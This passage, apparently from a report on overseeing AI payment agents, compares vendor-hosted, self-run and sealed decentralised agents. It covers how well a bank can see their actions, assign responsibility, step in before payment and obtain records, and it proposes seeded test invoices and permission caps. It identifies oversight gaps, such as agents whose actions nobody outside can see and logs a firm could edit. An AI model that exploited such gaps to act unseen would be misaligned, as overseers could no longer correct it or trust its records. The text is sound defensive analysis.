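The bank could send all three agents a harmless invoice with a changed account number and see whether they pay it. For the sealed agent, whose work nobody outside can see, the bank would learn how it behaved that day, but not whether anyone could later find out why.

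If the bank would learn of a mistake only after the money was gone, it should require approval beforehand. If it can't see what else the agent is doing, it should limit the agent's permissions until it can tolerate the worst possible loss. If no identifiable person or organization would be accountable for that loss, the bank should refuse.

| | Hosted by the software company | Run on the firm's own machine | Sealed on decentralised infrastructure |
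|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read and do? | Yes, from the company's trace, for routes that pass a seeded test | Only if the firm keeps a log and shares it | No, except for payments on the public ledger |
| Are any payments missing from the record? | The bank can estimate this by matching its log with the company's | The same, but the firm could edit its log to fit the bank's | None from known addresses, but the agent may have others |
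| Who is responsible? | Yes, from customer records and the history of settings | The firm, though perhaps not which employee | Often unknown |
| Did it break a rule? | Yes, for payees, limits and approvals | Payees and limits, from the bank's own records | Only rules that payments reveal, such as a ban on an address |
| Can anyone step in before the money goes? | Yes, if the harness or the bank holds the payment | Yes, at the bank | Only if a payment service or smart contract holds it |
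| Can an investigator get the records? | Yes, by contract or court order | Yes, if the firm cooperates or police seize the machine | No, unless the agent's verified code sends a log to an auditor |
| What should the bank do? | Allow routine payments, require approval for new accounts, and block any route that fails a seeded test | Narrow permissions to known payees and a low cap, and have a named person at the firm approve anything else | Refuse, unless an identifiable owner accepts liability and the verified code includes a logger, and even then set a low cap and require approval for new accounts |
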